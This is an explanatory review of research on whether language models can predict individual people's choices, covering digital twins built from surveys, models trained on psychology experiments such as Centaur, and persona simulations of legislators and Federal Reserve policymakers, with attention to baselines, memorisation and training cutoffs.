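Someone who maximises expected value would choose a certain $5 over a 50% chance of $8, because the gamble is worth $4 on average. *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng et al., 2024) compared predictions with human choices on 9,831 problems of this kind. Human choices had a correlation of 0.48 with the choice that maximises expected value, while GPT-4o's predictions of those choices, when it reasoned step by step, had a correlation of 0.94. When asked to predict what monkeys would choose, GPT-4o made less rational predictions that were closer to what people had done.

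Newer models have the same problem. Zhang and Ma tested whether twins built on six more recent models would show 16 well-known effects that the participants in Twin-2K-500 had shown in experiments on judgement. The twins reproduced between 5 and 11 of the effects, depending on the model, with DeepSeek V4-Flash reproducing the most. One of the experiments measures anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls people's estimates towards it. When asked to estimate the number of African countries, twins built on Qwen 2.5 Max gave the correct answer, 54, in 99.95% of cases, so no anchor could have much effect on them. In a scenario about a vaccine, about 45% of people typically refuse it, but only 0.2% to 9.4% of the twins built on five of the six models did.

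The twins' files included the participants' results on 85 questions about mental abilities, but these were evidently not enough to make the model reproduce the participants' limits. Liu and colleagues suggest that the training text is partly responsible, since editors have removed many mistakes from books and articles. Training a model to be a helpful assistant may add to the problem.

The twins made a different error on famous experiments, apparently reproducing the published literature instead of the participants' behaviour. People tend to stay with whichever option is preselected for them. Peng and colleagues' participants showed this default effect when choosing an energy plan but not when deciding about organ donation. Their twins showed a strong effect for organ donation, the subject of a well-known 2003 paper, and none for the energy plan. In another study, reminders about accuracy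 did not reliably make participants less willing to share false headlines than true ones, but they did have this effect on the twins, as earlier research would predict.

Over-rationality is mainly an error about the group, but it can also erase the differences between individuals. In one of Zhang and Ma's tasks, all the models chose the best strategy, which only 30% of participants had chosen. Researchers who knew the true percentage could correct the average, but they still couldn't tell from the models' answers which participants were in the 30%.

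### Who gets the better twin

Peng and colleagues' digital twins were more accurate for participants with more education and higher incomes, and for those with moderate politics and moderate religious attendance. Peng and colleagues suspect that the training text represents these groups better.

Part of the pattern has a simpler explanation. Predictions that stay close to the average are most accurate for people whose answers are close to the average, and moderates probably give more such answers. In the well-being study, the models' errors were largest for people who rated their lives at 4 or below on a scale from 0 to 10, and smallest for people who answered 6 to 8. An ordinary regression fitted only to the survey data had the same weakness to a lesser degree.

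Differences between countries are stronger evidence that the training text matters. Pataranutaporn and colleagues found larger errors in poorer countries and in those where fewer people use the internet. Adjusted for people's circumstances, life satisfaction in the survey ranged from 2.1 points below the American level to 1.0 point above it, depending on the country. The models usually predicted differences of no more than half a point. They underestimated how satisfied Mexicans, Colombians and Peruvians are, and predicted that Ethiopians, Iraqis and Zimbabweans would be only slightly less satisfied than Americans. Adding information about the context to the prompt reduced the bias but did not remove it.

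### Other surveys, other models

The Columbia team built the twins, chose the questions and recruited from a single pool of Americans, so its results should be compared with other tests. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses data from a Dutch panel that surveys the same households year after year. The researchers gave three models the earlier answers of 500 people and tested the models on answers from 2023.

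Without any personal information, GPT-5.4 chose the same option as the person 47.8% of the time. Adding 34 background facts raised this to 50.7%, and a written summary of the person's earlier answers raised it to 52.1%. When a search step also picked out the most relevant of those answers, agreement reached 53.1%. Gemini 3 Flash did best, at 53.6%. Personal information improved the spread of answers across the whole sample much more than it improved agreement with each person. But when Jia and colleagues sorted the people and their twins separately into types by their answers, the two sets of types had almost nothing in common.

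Accuracy hardly differed by gender, age or type of household, but it fell sharply for people with rare patterns of answers and for questions on which people disagreed a lot. Jia and colleagues did not compare people by education or income, so their result does not contradict Peng's. But it suggests that twins are least accurate for unusual people, whatever group they belong to.

Zhang and Ma used different models from Peng but got similar results for individuals. On most of the Twin-2K-500 tasks, the correlation across people was below 0.30, and on about half of them it was no better than chance. Predicting personality from the answers most relevant to a trait worked almost as well as using the full record, but predicting it from demographic facts worked much worse.

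They also built twins from a survey that followed Americans through the Covid-19 pandemic. Telling the models the date and what was happening at the time barely changed their accuracy, even though the models usually recognised the events. That is discouraging for anyone who, like the restaurant owner in March 2020, wants to know how people will react to new circumstances.

Interviews seem to have a similar limitation. *麻省理工等提出HugAgent* (2026), a report on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, describes a test in which researchers at MIT and elsewhere interviewed 54 people about topics such as health care and public surveillance. The best model accuracy was 77.6% for inferring people's current beliefs and 68.6% for predicting how they would respond to a new situation. Participants matched their own answers from two weeks earlier 85.7% of the time. GPT-4o's accuracy on the new situations rose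 from 39.8% to 63.1% when it could read the person's interview. But longer interviews did not reliably help more, and one model's accuracy fell slightly as the interviews went on.

GPT-4o was right only 49.4% of the time about whether someone's opinion on health care would change. When it correctly predicted a change, it was usually right about the direction. An interview may reveal what a person cares about but not how much it would take to change her mind.

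The well-being study is the least favourable to the models. Their average error was between 1.57 and 1.80 points, compared with 1.37 for the regression. The regression had the advantage of learning from other people's answers to the same question. The four models, which included GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, were small even by 2025 standards, so the size of the gap may be out of date.

### Are twins good or bad at politics?

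Peng and colleagues found that the twins correlated less with people on political outcomes than on others. Ahn and colleagues found nearly the opposite in Twin-2K-500, where GPT-4.1-mini recovered much more individual signal on ten policy questions than on 29 other questions. These findings seem to conflict, since the participants came from the same pool and the files held much the same information.

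Part of the explanation is that Ahn and Peng compare politics with different things. Ahn's other questions came from experiments on judgement, where the model recovered almost nothing, so nearly any topic would look good by comparison. Peng's other outcomes include personality and attitudes to technology, which the twins predicted relatively well, and quantitative intuition, which the 85 ability questions in the file obviously help to predict.

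The political questions probably differ too. Ahn's ten questions are about whether the participant supports a policy, and the file includes her party and ideology, which are strong clues to her answer. The 19 studies include questions where party loyalty is a weaker guide, such as what participants think of people who donate to both parties. On these, a model that relies on ideology could easily rank people wrongly.

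Jia and colleagues list politics and values among the subjects on which their twins did best, but that result concerns the spread of answers in the whole sample, so it does not help decide between the other two findings. Most plausibly, twins can predict political opinions that follow party lines but lose this advantage on other political questions. The data from the 19 studies are public, so somebody could test this by scoring the two kinds of question separately.

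### What twins are good for

A correlation of 0.197 is enough to rank people roughly. If answers follow a bell curve, the twins would correctly pick which of two people gives the higher answer about 56% of the time. The 10% of people with the highest predictions would also score, on average, about a third of a standard deviation above the mean. A charity with a limited budget could reasonably use this ranking to decide whom to write to first, after checking that doing so would not neglect groups the model predicts badly.

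Twins can also help draft surveys. Jia and colleagues recommend them for early testing, such as finding questions that nearly everyone will answer the same way. Twins are less likely to reveal that a question confuses people or assumes knowledge they lack, since the model usually has that knowledge.

Digital twins are a poor substitute for an opinion survey. On average, their mean answer was 0.35 standard deviations away from the human mean, which Peng and colleagues compare to the error from surveying about ten people. A researcher who can survey a hundred people would get a better estimate that way.

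Using twins in experiments is riskier still, as the reversed results on organ donation and energy plans show. Peng and colleagues asked 68 people, mostly academics and managers, to predict the results of five of the experiments for both participants and twins. The true effect on participants fell within the margin of error of the average forecast in all five experiments, but the effect on twins did so in only two. Even experts could not reliably predict how the twins would behave.

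A digital twin's answer is at most weak evidence for a decision about one particular person, unless that person's file already comes close to answering the question. The twins' accuracy of 74.8% is not reassuring, because the model scored 73.4% without knowing who the person was.

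## Whether training on human behaviour helps

Most of the digital twins described so far ran on general-purpose models, which learned about each participant only from the prompt. Another approach is to fine-tune a model on records of what thousands of people have done, so that it already knows a good deal about human behaviour when it meets somebody new. The argument for expecting this to work has three premises:

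1. People's choices follow regularities that a model can learn.
2. A large enough collection of recorded choices reveals those regularities.
3. A model that has learned them needs only a few observations of a new person to predict what that person will do.

All three seem to hold for a driving instructor who has taught hundreds of pupils and knows after ten minutes which mistakes a new one will make. There is good evidence that the first two hold for language models, at least in laboratory tasks. Researchers have hardly tested the third, which matters most for predicting an individual.

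### Sixty people and two slot machines

In a psychology experiment called the horizon task, participants choose again and again between two slot machines with unknown payouts. They have to decide when to stay with the machine that has paid well and when to try the other. To use such data, researchers write out the session as text, including the choices and their results, and have a model predict each choice from what came before. The penalty is the same negative logarithm as in pretraining. An average penalty is easier to interpret as a probability:

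$$\text{typical probability of the actual choice} = e^{-\text{average penalty}}$$

A penalty of 0.69 corresponds to 50%, which is no better than tossing a coin between two machines.

*Turning large language models into cognitive models* (Binz and Schulz, 2023) used 67,200 choices by 60 participants in this task. Binz and Schulz recorded the internal activity of Meta's LLaMA model as it read each problem, then fitted a simple formula to predict the choice from that activity. They called the combination CENTaUR. LLaMA alone did no better than chance. CENTaUR did better than a leading psychological model of the task, and narrowly outperformed a specialised model on a separate set of 13,000 problems about gambles.

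Binz and Schulz then let both models adjust their settings to each participant. The percentages below follow from their published penalties.

| Typical probability of the actual choice (%) | Same settings for everyone | Settings adjusted to each person |
|---|---|---|
| CENTaUR | 67.9 | 70.0 |
| Psychological model | 64.9 | 69.8 |

Adjusting the settings for each person improved both models and removed nearly all of CENTaUR's lead. Either model did better with individual settings than the other did without them, so in this task, information about the person helped more than switching to a language model. But the participants made 1,120 choices each on average, and the individual settings drew on nearly all of them, far more than the few observations described in the third premise.

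### Centaur

Two years later, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a language model on 160 experiments. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, published in *Nature*, describes the model, now spelled Centaur, and its training data, Psych-101. The data contain 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people in tasks that test learning, memory, planning and decisions about risk. The team left the weights of Llama 3.1 70B unchanged and trained additional weights equal to 0.15% of the original number. They penalised the model only for errors in predicting participants' choices, so it learned to predict people's behaviour and not the wording of the instructions.

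Researchers can test a model trained on human behaviour on people or on whole tasks held out of the training data. For the first test, Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the other 10%. A model can pass this test by learning what people typically do in that experiment, much as the item-mean baseline does for survey questions. Holding out whole tasks shows whether the regularities carry over to a new situation. Predicting what a particular person will do in a new kind of situation requires both kinds of generalisation, and also the ability to tell that person apart from others.

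| Typical probability of the actual choice (%) | Centaur | Llama without the training | Psychological models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 64 | 56 | 57 |
| Familiar task with a new cover story | 60 | 53 | 54 |
| Slot-machine task with three options | 66 | 54 | 38 |
| Logical reasoning, a new subject | 19 | 15 | not tested |

These percentages also come from the published penalties and can be compared only within a row. In the second row, magic carpets replaced the spaceships of the familiar version. In the third, the psychological model used settings from the two-machine task and barely beat random guessing among three options. Centaur's training data included no tasks with exactly three machines, though it included some with more. Centaur also did well on six other experiments, including some on moral decisions and economic games.

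This is strong support for the first premise and reasonable support for the second. How much Centaur learned about individuals is less clear. Its prompt included everything the participant had already done in the session, so it could adapt to an unusually cautious person, while the psychological models had to use the same settings for everyone. The results from 2023 suggest that this difference could account for much of Centaur's lead.

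One analysis in the *Nature* paper supports the same conclusion. Participants chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. Binz and colleagues looked for choices that Centaur had predicted well but a simpler formula had missed, and used them to improve the formula. The improved version, which combined two rules of thumb with settings fitted to each participant, predicted choices as well as Centaur did.

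### What the critics dispute

Much of the criticism of Centaur concerns whether it explains the human mind. In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) argue that it models behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mental mechanism. They point out that nobody has given human participants the text versions of the tasks, so people and model have never faced quite the same experiment. They also calculate that the model has 7,000 weights for every recorded choice. That ratio overstates the risk of overfitting (learning the accidents of the data instead of its regularities), since training adjusted only about ten weights per choice. In the *Science* article *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind. Others are skeptical*, O'Grady (2025) reports similar doubts from other cognitive scientists.

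How a model arrives at its predictions matters if the situation is about to change, even though forecasting does not require a theory of the mind. The Brighter Side of News' *New study challenges claim that AI can think like a human* describes a test in which researchers from Zhejiang removed the task instructions from Centaur's prompts, leaving only the record of what happened. They concluded that Centaur had probably overfitted, learning patterns in the answers instead of what the tasks required. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* makes a related argument.

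Suppose the shortcut is a rule such as "people tend to repeat what they did last time". This would disappoint a psychologist, but it would help predict a participant's next choice because it relies on that participant's own behaviour. It would stop working once the task changed in a way that gave people a reason to behave differently. It could therefore score well on held-out people and still fail for the restaurant owner at the start of a lockdown.

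Centaur may also do worse when it has no real choices to build on. In the main tests it always saw what the participant had actually done up to that point. In a simulation it has to continue from its own earlier outputs, so that one uncharacteristic choice can lead to more. Binz and colleagues ran three such simulations and found the results convincingly human. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, tested both prediction and simulation against psychological models and were less impressed, as their title indicates. (AlphaFold is Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins.)

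*Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (September 2026) reported a more favourable result. AI agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro developed theories of how people choose between options, using experiments in which Centaur simulated all the participants. The researchers then tested the theories against ten experiments with real people and found that such theories can generalise to humans. However, the theories had to predict the share of people who would choose each option, and Centaur can provide good information about that share even if it cannot predict which people will choose which option.

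### Turning a raw model into an assistant

Almost everyone who asks a model to predict a person uses an assistant such as ChatGPT. Post-training, the phases that turn a raw model into an assistant, rewards helpful and correct answers, but people's actual choices are often neither. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, using Psych-201, a successor to Psych-101 with 25.9 million responses from 208,021 participants in hundreds of experiments.

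They took three families of open models, Qwen, Llama and Olmo, for which both the raw model and its post-trained versions are available. Each model read the transcripts and gave a probability to every human response. For each experiment, Binz and colleagues then calculated an effect size called Cohen's $d$:

$$d = \frac{\text{average penalty after post-training} - \text{average penalty of the raw model}}{\text{standard deviation of the penalties}}$$

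Averaged over experiments, the loss was 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models trained to process images. By convention, even 0.2 is a small effect. But the raw model did better in almost every direct comparison. The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior* gives average losses of 0.06 for economic games, 0.12 for reasoning experiments and 0.18 for language experiments.

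Overconfidence may be part of the explanation, but it cannot be all of it, because the assistants also identified the most common choice less often. An assistant that gives 95% to an option that 60% of people choose receives a larger penalty even though it has identified the most common choice. The result is consistent with the digital twins' over-rational answers.

The loss has grown with each generation of Qwen models. For versions trained to follow instructions, it was 0.02 in Qwen2, 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Post-training now removes more of what the model learned about human behaviour in pretraining. New assistants do not necessarily predict people worse than old ones did, because the raw models improved over the same period. Outsiders do not know whether the same is true of Claude, GPT or Gemini, because the companies that make them do not release the raw versions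 of their best models.

Training on human behaviour can improve a model's predictions of people. On Psych-201 tasks that were not in its training, Centaur predicted people better than it had before that training, by an average $d$ of 0.28. This gain is about twice the size of the drop in a typical reasoning model. Whether later training helps or hurts prediction therefore depends on what it rewards.

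Binz and colleagues also used Psych-201 to test whether personal details help. For many participants, the dataset records age, gender, nationality, education, clinical diagnoses or questionnaire scores, and they put whatever was available at the start of the prompt as a short interview. The benefit ranged from −0.02 to 0.02 depending on the model, which is practically nothing. Whether the model was raw or post-trained made no difference. The details did not help even in experiments on development, where age is known to affect behaviour.

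Age and personality may still help predict people's behaviour in general. The transcripts contain the participant's earlier choices, so for most responses the test measures how much personal details add to a record of that person's behaviour in the same task. If a 12-year-old has been choosing impulsively for fifty rounds, telling the model her age adds little.

### Training on personality

A company laboratory has tried to combine training with detailed descriptions of individuals. *Decoding the Human Factor* (Yellin, Ezra and colleagues, 2026) presents a "Large Behavioral Model" intended for uses such as negotiation analysis and strategic foresight. The researchers aimed to recruit 2,500 volunteers through the company's app, mostly in the United States with a smaller group in Israel. The volunteers filled in about 20 questionnaires, which yielded scores on 74 traits, from extraversion to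 intolerance of uncertainty, and answered questions about some of 55 scenarios involving trust, conflict, power or risk.

Yellin and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, on three quarters of the scenarios and tested it on the remaining 14 or so. Given a person's trait scores and a description of the situation, the model had to predict the person's answer, usually from five options. The comparison models received the same prompts but were not fine-tuned.

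| Traits in the prompt | Large Behavioral Model (% correct) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (% correct) | Llama 3.1 8B without the training (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 48.0 | 46.4 | 42.7 |
| 10 | 56.4 | 46.8 | 42.4 |
| 20 | 62.2 | 46.0 | 42.7 |
| 74 | 62.8 | 46.8 | 42.7 |

When given only the five standard personality traits, the trained model and Claude showed no statistically significant difference in performance. As the number of traits rose to 20, the trained model improved by 14 percentage points, while Claude did not improve. Yellin and colleagues conclude that a model needs training to use a detailed personality profile.

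The improvement may have another explanation, because the study held out scenarios but does not report holding out people. The model may therefore have trained on a participant's answers to other scenarios, each paired with the same list of trait scores. A long list of scores is nearly unique to one participant, and a longer one makes the participant easier to recognise. The model could then do well partly by remembering how that person had answered before. If so, the improvement is evidence for the value of past choices but little evidence about traits. Testing the model on new people would show whether it relied on this kind of memory.

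It is also unclear how much of the accuracy reflects what most people would answer, because the paper gives no score for always choosing the most common option. Untrained Llama was right 42.5% of the time with five traits, but its balanced accuracy, which counts rare answers as much as common ones by averaging the success rate for each answer, was only 24%. Guessing would give about 20%, so the model evidently got most of its correct answers by picking popular options. The trained model's later gains cannot all come from this, since macro-F1, which also gives weight to rare answers, rose from 0.26 to 0.48. The paper also reports two different scores for Grok 4 with the same five traits, 45.4% in one comparison and 37.0% in another, without explaining the difference.

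The participants in all of this work were volunteers describing choices they remembered making or imagined they would make, not real strategic decision-makers. In one example, a man recalls his manager pressing him to do work that would fail an inspection. The prompt includes his description of the episode, how strong the pressure was and how clearly he saw that it was wrong, and the model must predict whether he complied. A negotiator trying to anticipate the other side's next move would have no such account, because the other side has not made the move yet.

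### Twins from a German household survey

*Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) tested what to put in the prompt more systematically than any earlier study, but did not train a model. It built twins of 500 participants in the German Socio-Economic Panel, which has surveyed the same households since 1984, using up to 766 of each person's answers. The twins then answered 183 other questions from the same survey. The study compared 60 combinations of three open models, five amounts of information, two ways of presenting it, and answering with or without reasoning first.

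Giving the models the full record instead of 38 background facts raised accuracy by 5.2 percentage points on average and the correlation across people by 0.22. The best combinations reached an accuracy of 78.8% and a correlation of 0.59, three times the 0.197 found for the American twins. One model's accuracy was 65–66% without any personal information and 76.2% with the full record. The corresponding gain for the American twins was only 1.4 points.

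The questions probably explain most of this difference. Kinzinger and Hartmann divided the survey's questions at random, so the twins had to answer questions about the same areas of life as those in their files. Of the 183 test questions, 41 were about migration and integration, 30 about housing and household services, and only 7 about attitudes, values or personality. Someone's answers about her job and rent reveal a lot about her income and the size of her flat. Filling in such gaps is useful to a company with incomplete customer records, but predicting what a customer will decide is a different task.

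The comparison of prompt formats is more widely applicable. One format contained the person's actual answers, and the other a written summary about a third as long. With the full record, the actual answers gave higher accuracy for every model, by up to 9.8 points. Summaries lose detail, as with one woman who had chosen the lowest of six levels for how annoyed she gets when others take attention away from her, but whose summary said only that she "does not react annoyed". Across all amounts of information, though, the format hardly affected how well the twins ranked people, as in the American study. Reasoning improved the ranking for two of the three models, but not the accuracy.

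Kinzinger and Hartmann also expected the questions on which Germans differ most to be the most informative, but adding these first worked no better than adding questions in random order. They did not try choosing the questions most relevant to the question the twin had to answer, which the other evidence suggests would work better.

### Traits, life stories and past choices

A person's past choices in decisions of the same kind are probably the best information for predicting their next one. The clearest comparison comes from the economic games in Park's study, where people's earlier choices predicted what they did far better than a two-hour interview did. In the horizon task, past choices also helped when the next problem was not an exact repeat. In Psych-201, personal details added almost nothing once a model could see how someone had been choosing.

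A life story is the second-best source, and it may be the only one when a person has never faced the decision before. Trait scores look weakest. Their best result comes from the Large Behavioral Model, which may have been recognising people it had already seen. Fine-tuning doesn't change this order by itself. It can teach a model how people in general behave, but in the two attempts with digital twins it reduced the person-by-item signal, which past choices supply best.

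For the third premise, this means the right few observations may be enough, though nobody has yet measured how many a model like Centaur needs. Researchers could test this by giving it 1, 10 or 100 of a participant's earlier choices, then swapping in somebody else's choices from the same task and measuring how much worse its predictions become. Outside the laboratory, such records of past choices exist mainly for people whose job is to make the same kind of decision repeatedly and in public.

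## Predicting judges, legislators and central bankers

Officials are the fairest test of whether a model can predict a named person's decisions, because researchers can give the model that person's record, ask what the person will do next, and check the answer once the decision is public. Members of the European Parliament cast thousands of recorded votes in a five-year term and explain many of them in speeches. US Supreme Court justices sign their opinions, and Federal Reserve policymakers regularly give their views on inflation in public. However, a high score on such a test can still be misleading.

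### Right 90% of the time without predicting a single defection

Suppose the members of a parliament follow their party in 90% of votes. A model that always predicts the party line is right 90% of the time but misses every defection. The party line is like the item-mean baseline for survey answers, and a defection is a member's deviation from that baseline.

Now suppose another model predicts 100 defections, of which 40 really happen. It is right about 840 of the loyal votes and 40 of the defections, so it scores 88%. That is worse than the party line, although a party whip would much rather have this model's list. Each member on it has a 40% chance of defecting, compared with 10% for a member picked at random. If members can only vote for or against,

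$$\text{model's accuracy} = \text{party line's accuracy} + \frac{\text{defections it predicted correctly} - \text{false alarms}}{\text{number of votes}}$$

A model predicts votes more accurately than assuming everyone follows the party line only if more than half of the defections it predicts are real, which is difficult when defections are rare. Studies are more informative when they report how many of the actual defections a model found and how many of its predicted defections were real.

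Judges have no party whip, but their votes are also correlated. Many Supreme Court cases end in unanimous or nearly unanimous decisions, as *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) points out. *DRAssist* (2025) describes an older statistical method that predicted 83% of individual justices' votes from the other eight justices' votes in the same case and voting patterns in earlier cases, without any information about what the case was about. This method cannot forecast a decision, because nobody has the other eight votes in advance, but it shows how closely a justice's vote is related to her colleagues' votes.

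### Forty-seven votes in the European Parliament

In *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament*, Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier (2025) tried to predict 27,770 individual votes by 710 members on 47 important proposals from 2024. Members belong to national parties, which form European groups such as the Socialists and Democrats. A member whose party and group disagree has to choose between them, which makes defections more interesting than in most parliaments.

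The prompt gave the model a persona with the member's name, gender, age, birthplace, country, national party and European group. It also contained the speeches the groups' representatives had made about the proposal, in random order and without the speakers' names or groups. The model then voted for or against the proposal, or abstained. In the best set-up, it wrote out its reasoning first.

Kreutner and colleagues measured success with a weighted F1 score. For each of the three possible votes, F1 combines precision, the share of the model's predictions of that vote that were right, with recall, the share of the actual votes of that kind that it found:

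$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The weighted score is the average of the three scores, with more weight on the more common votes. The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, scored 0.793, which is not the share of votes it predicted correctly. About 77% of the real votes were in favour, so always predicting "for" would be right about 77% of the time but would score only 0.666, because it would get every other vote wrong.

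The paper does not report how well the real party line would have predicted votes. The closest comparison is a rule that classified each group representative's speech as supportive or not and assigned that position to the whole group. It scored 0.762 with a small classifier trained on earlier speeches and 0.755 with Llama as the classifier. The personas did a little better, even though they had to infer which arguments their group would accept. But a classifier can misclassify a speech, so this rule is weaker than knowing the party line.

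Yang, Han and Baldwin (2025), in *Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models*, provide the missing baseline for a different set of European Parliament votes. They gave models a member's speech from the debate and asked how that member had voted. On a test with equal numbers of votes for and against, GPT-4o was right 84.2% of the time, compared with 88.3% for predicting that each member would vote with the majority of their group. Across the whole dataset, members agreed with their group in 95.3% of votes on average.

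That rule used hindsight, because it took the group's position from the votes themselves. But groups usually make their position known beforehand, so a journalist could apply nearly the same rule in advance. GPT-4o had the member's own words on the subject, which looks like better evidence, but it predicted votes less accurately than the party-line rule did. Some of its errors came from treating complaints about how a policy was working as opposition to the policy, or from taking sarcasm literally.

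### The group or the member?

Party membership seems to account for most of what the personas contributed. In Kreutner and colleagues' test with the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the model scored 0.681 with the member's name alone, 0.722 with the name and national party, and 0.728 with the full persona, which added the European group and four other personal details.

This smaller model's personas disagreed with their own groups almost as much as real members do, so it was not simply giving everyone in a group the same vote. But a model can predict the right amount of dissent and still choose the wrong dissenters. The larger Llama 3.1 70B identified a group's majority position in 86% of cases. For centrist groups, it was usually right about the group's position, and most of its errors were on members who voted against that position. Predicting those votes correctly would have shown knowledge of the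 individual.

Kreutner and colleagues also found a centre-left lean. When they gave the two larger models no persona at all, both supported 43 of the 47 proposals, which put them closest to the Socialists and Democrats and the liberal Renew group. The personas' scores show a similar pattern:

| Group | Always predicting "for" | Llama 3.1 70B with personas |
|---|---|---|
| The Left | 0.521 | 0.711 |
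| Greens | 0.768 | 0.867 |
| Socialists and Democrats | 0.909 | 0.924 |
| Renew (liberal) | 0.901 | 0.900 |
| European People's Party (centre-right) | 0.762 | 0.804 |
| European Conservatives and Reformists | 0.283 | 0.592 |
| Identity and Democracy (far right) | 0.135 | 0.529 |

The model scored best for the Socialists and Renew, but those groups supported almost everything, and always predicting "for" scored about as well. The personas improved predictions most for the two groups on the right, where the final scores were lowest. The scores alone are weak evidence of a political lean, since a model that tends to predict "for" regardless of the input would produce much the same pattern.

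To test how much the speeches mattered, Kreutner and colleagues had Llama rewrite each one to argue the opposite side using the same information. Without a persona, the model then supported 32 proposals, down from 43. With personas, the score fell only from 0.772 to 0.753 (both without written reasoning), but simulated members of The Left and the two right-wing groups switched their votes much more often than simulated centrists did.

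A real member with firm views should not change her vote because the speeches are reversed. Kreutner and colleagues conclude that models struggle to keep to a persona whose politics differ from their own. But the centrist personas may have seemed steady simply because they vote yes on nearly everything, whatever the speeches contain. The speeches were also the model's main source of information about each proposal, so reversing them may have changed what the proposal seemed to be.

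Models can more easily outperform a party-line prediction when the people they predict are not subject to party discipline. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) used data from an experiment in which Brazilians chose between pairs of policies from the programmes of Lula and Bolsonaro, the two main presidential candidates in 2022. Fine-tuned models predicted their choices better than a rule that left-wing people always prefer Lula's policies and right-wing people Bolsonaro's. The participants were ordinary citizens choosing one policy at a time, without colleagues or a career to consider.

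### Seventeen central bankers and one decision

The Federal Open Market Committee sets American interest rates at eight scheduled meetings a year. It has 19 members when full, 12 of whom vote at any one meeting. Members known as hawks favour higher rates to control inflation, and those known as doves favour lower rates to protect jobs. In *A Persona-based Rate Action Index*, Helm and Dassori (2026) built personas of 17 members from 883 public documents, including speeches, testimony and meeting transcripts.

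A language model first reduced the documents to 24,333 short statements of position, each with a speaker and a date. Each persona consisted of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, the member's official biography, and a search tool that found the member's most relevant statements for each question. Before each meeting, the personas received the current inflation, unemployment and interest rates and answered 30 questions about monetary policy. A program turned every answer into a list of numbers and measured whether it was closer to a set of typical hawkish statements or a set of typical dovish ones. The index was the average over all the personas, and a simple classifier used it to predict whether the committee would raise, hold or cut the rate.

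The study predicts the committee's decision and never compares a persona's answer with that member's own vote. The table gives the results for the 32 meetings from 2022 to 2025, with the published percentages converted into meeting counts.

| Method | Meetings predicted correctly (of 32) |
|---|---|
| Repeat the previous decision | 25 |
| Index from all the personas | 22 |
| Index from the chair's persona alone | 22 |
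| Ask each persona to vote | 17 |
| Classifier using only the economic figures | 16 |
| Always predict "hold" | 15 |

The index did better than the economic figures alone, so the personas added something. But the chair's persona did as well by itself as all 17 together, which suggests that the differences between members added little. Predicting that the committee would repeat its previous decision did better still, although that method always fails when the committee changes course. The index was right about two of the seven changes of course and missed all six cuts.

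The best evidence about individuals is that the personas' answers ranked 16 members from most dovish to most hawkish in roughly the order of their reputations. The rank correlation was 0.63, meaning about 81% of pairs of members were in the right order. Averaging the members' real statements gave the same correlation without any personas. A decision also depends on what a member thinks in a particular month, which a reputation built over a whole career may not reflect.

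Predicting individual votes on this committee would be an extreme case of the party-line problem. Members rarely dissent formally, so predicting that everyone will vote with the majority would nearly always be right. The dissents would be the informative votes, and there may be too few of them for a reliable test.

### Decisions the model may have read about

A model can also score well because the answer was in its training data, which include news reports, official records and Wikipedia articles describing public figures' decisions. Only decisions made after a model's training cutoff, the date its training data end, can be a real test of prediction. Having the answers in the training data is a much smaller problem for digital twins of ordinary people, whose survey answers seldom appear online under their names.

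GPT-4o-mini's training data end in late 2023, in the middle of the period covered by the Federal Reserve test. All 11 rate rises came before then and all six cuts came after. The index identified the rises well, but on the later meetings it did no better than always predicting "hold". Its success on the rises may have reflected outcomes memorised in training, or it may be bad at recognising a coming cut. The evidence does not separate these explanations, but memorisation alone is less likely because the personas' direct votes came from the same model and were right only 17 times.

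Another experiment suggests that GPT-4o-mini does not automatically reproduce facts from its training data. In *Modeling Hawkish-Dovish Latent Beliefs in Multi-Agent Debate-Based LLMs*, Takano, Hirano and Nakagawa (2025) had the model simulate seven invented committee members, from strong hawk to strong dove, debating the decision at 60 meetings between 2000 and 2025. They gave it the date and the two previous decisions, and chose the meetings so that repeating the last decision would always be wrong. Most of the outcomes must have been in the training data, but the simulated committee got only 31 of the 60 right, when always predicting "hold" would have got 30.

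Such results don't make it safe to ignore the training cutoff, because newer and larger models have memorized far more. *FedSight AI* (Hou, Rao and colleagues, 2025) reports 93.75% accuracy for a simulated committee on the meetings of 2023 and 2024, which corresponds to 15 of 16 meetings. Repeating the previous decision would have been right for 12. When the paper appeared in December 2025, many models in common use had training data that reached into 2024. A score like this is impressive only if the model's training data ended before the meetings it had to predict.

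Information can also leak through the prompt. The Federal Reserve publishes full transcripts of its meetings about five years late. Helm and Dassori let their personas use a transcript only from its publication date onwards. When they used the meeting date instead, the index got 24 meetings right, up from 22. The transcripts were from earlier meetings, so they didn't contain the answers, but they gave the personas information that no outside forecaster had at the time.

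The European Parliament study is less likely to have tested the model on votes it saw in training. According to Meta, Llama's training data ended before the first of the 47 votes, which took place on 16 January 2024, though outsiders cannot verify this. The training data probably included information about earlier votes on similar proposals, but using that is legitimate, since anyone who follows the parliament would do the same.

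### Sounding like someone

A model can imitate how someone talks without being able to predict what they will do. *Toward a digital twin of U.S. Congress* (Helm, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested both abilities on the same members of Congress, using over 3 million posts from their official Twitter accounts. For each member, Llama 3 8B received the first 20 characters of a real post, along with a similar earlier post by the same member, and completed the text. For 16 of 100 members, a program could distinguish the generated posts from real ones no better than it could distinguish two sets of that member's real posts.

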